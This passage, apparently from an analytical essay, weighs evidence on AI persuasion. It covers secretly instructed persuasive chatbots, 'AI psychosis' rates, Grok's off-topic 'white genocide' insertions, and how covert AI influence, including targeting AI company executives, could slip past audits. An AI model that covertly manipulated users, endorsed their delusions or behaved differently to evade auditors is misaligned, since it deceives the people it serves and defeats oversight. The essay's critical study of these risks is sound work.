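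The comparison probably exaggerates the lasting difference between the two methods. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but by then many of the hidden arguments were weeks old. If the open conversation's effect faded to about 14% of its original size, as the AI's did in the British follow-up, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05. That is close to the hidden arguments' effect of 0.034, although that effect might fade too.

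A determined company might have a larger effect, since the hidden instructions were deliberately restrained and the researchers had not trained the models specially to persuade. But the researchers chose basic income because few people have fixed views on it, and they expected smaller effects in a prominent election.

### From opinions to power

A persuader's effect on an election depends on reach as well as skill. If 2% of voters had an open conversation that moved them by 21 points, support across the electorate would shift by 0.42 points. A hidden campaign that reached 40% of voters and moved them by one point would shift it by 0.4 points. Either could decide a very close vote, but the winner under the usual rules would still have to deal with courts, rivals and the next election.

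The donations were small too. At 21.3 pence per conversation, raising £1 million would take about 4.7 million conversations. People might give more to a cause they cared about, or less if the money were not a bonus they had just received.

Followers of Lenin or Hitler had to join, pay dues, fight in the street or risk prison, while participants in these experiments only moved a slider on a screen, at no risk to themselves. Having followers was also not enough, since Hitler still needed President Hindenburg to appoint him chancellor.

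That last example could also make AI more worrying. If power depends on a few people, the average effect on thousands of survey participants may matter less than whether an AI can win over one president or general. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* names the heads of AI companies as the obvious first targets, because their models write code that runs almost everywhere. A conversation that moves the average person by 13 points might not move an executive with advisers and a fixed opinion, or it might be the start of months of private conversation. The experiments tested neither situation, and there is no obvious set of historical cases to supply a base rate.

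### People deluded by chatbots

An average can also hide a few people who respond very strongly. The same essay cites "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that appear or worsen during chatbot use. It treats these cases as clear evidence that existing AIs can "hack" people, and concludes that a superintelligence could easily summon "vast hordes" of followers.

Much of the evidence consists of positive cases. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* features ChatGPT users describing their own delusions. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm from users, relatives and others, and found delusions in 102 (55%). The survey was about harm, so this figure doesn't measure how many chatbot users become deluded. The chatbot had endorsed the false belief in 50 of the 102 cases. To judge whether this causes delusions, researchers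 would need to know how often chatbots endorse the odd beliefs of people who stay well.

Other studies do report how many users, conversations or patients they covered. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated rates among ChatGPT's weekly users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a search of medical records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, and PsyPost's *AI and mental health* describes a similar search in Denmark.

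| Population | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users active in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| ChatGPT users active in a given week | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Claude conversations, December 2025 | The AI confirmed a delusion or made up information | 0.076% |
| Claude conversations, December 2025 | Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
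| 215,712 mental health patients in Tennessee | Psychosis linked to chatbot use (28 patients) | 0.013% |
| Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark | Possible harm from chatbot use (38 patients) | 0.07% |

The rates aren't comparable, since some count people and others count conversations. They are also very uncertain. OpenAI warned that its categories overlap, that its estimates might change materially and that detecting rare conversations means accepting some false alarms. Suppose that 0.02% of users really showed these symptoms in a given week, and that a detector caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of users, and nearly three-quarters of those flags would be mistakes. A weekly rate also doesn't determine the yearly rate. If the same people showed signs every week, the yearly rate would be 0.07%, but if they were different people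 each week, it would be about 3.6%.

The ChatGPT figures also don't show what the chatbot caused. Schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300 worldwide, and some of those people use chatbots. Estimating the chatbot's effect would require comparing the rate of new symptoms among users with the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots.

The hospital figures probably miss many cases because they include only what a clinician thought to write down. Aarhus University's *New research*, an account of the Danish study, calls its cases "only the tip of the iceberg". In Tennessee, the chatbot had mostly worsened existing symptoms and rarely set off new ones. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of that study, compared the 28 patients with 17 whose chatbot use had been neutral and 28 who had delusions about AI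 but no recorded use of it. Those with AI psychosis were more often in their first psychotic episode. But every patient studied had psychosis, so the comparison can't show whether chatbots make psychosis more likely.

Low rates can still mean large numbers. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites OpenAI's estimates alongside the 800 million weekly users the company then reported. On those figures, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million showed possible signs of heightened attachment. By comparison, the Nazi movement had a little over 50,000 members when Hitler attempted his coup in 1923.

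But those 1.2 million people were scattered across the world and belonged to no organisation, and most may never have made a real sacrifice because a chatbot asked. The claim about hordes depends on how many would. The closest figure is from Sharma and colleagues, who found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. Their examples include people who regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, which is far from following orders.

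### Successes that nobody notices

Studies of revolution usually leave out the failures, but a record of covert AI influence is more likely to leave out the successes. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed at once because the claims were out of place. A chatbot that quietly favoured some sources over others might never have made the news. A list of known attempts will therefore contain too many clumsy ones and make AI influence look less effective than it is.

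The experiments suggest that people are poor at noticing when a chatbot is persuading or misleading them. Users of the secretly persuasive chatbot rated it as more biased and more eager to persuade, but only by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale, a difference the researchers could detect because they had a control group. In the British experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs or choices, so the people affected may be the least likely to complain.

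The absence of known successes is more reassuring when successes are more likely to be detected. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that five covert AI campaigns have succeeded and an 80% chance that none has. If each success had a one-in-five chance of coming to light, hearing of none should lower the 20% to about 8%. If the chance was one in fifty, it should fall only to about 18%. Hearing of none should not raise the probability in either case, so it is not evidence that hidden successes exist.

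Larger effects should be harder to hide. Velez and colleagues argue that a company wanting more influence would have to raise politics more often or argue more forcefully, and that outsiders could catch it by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and comparing the answers. Such audits would work best against a campaign aimed at everyone, and could easily miss a chatbot that behaved normally except with one official or executive.

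An AI that openly ran a country would be impossible to overlook, so the absence of one is strong evidence that it hasn't happened. The absence of known AI-backed politicians is much weaker evidence that there are none, because if an AI had secretly helped someone win office, outsiders might see only a good campaign.
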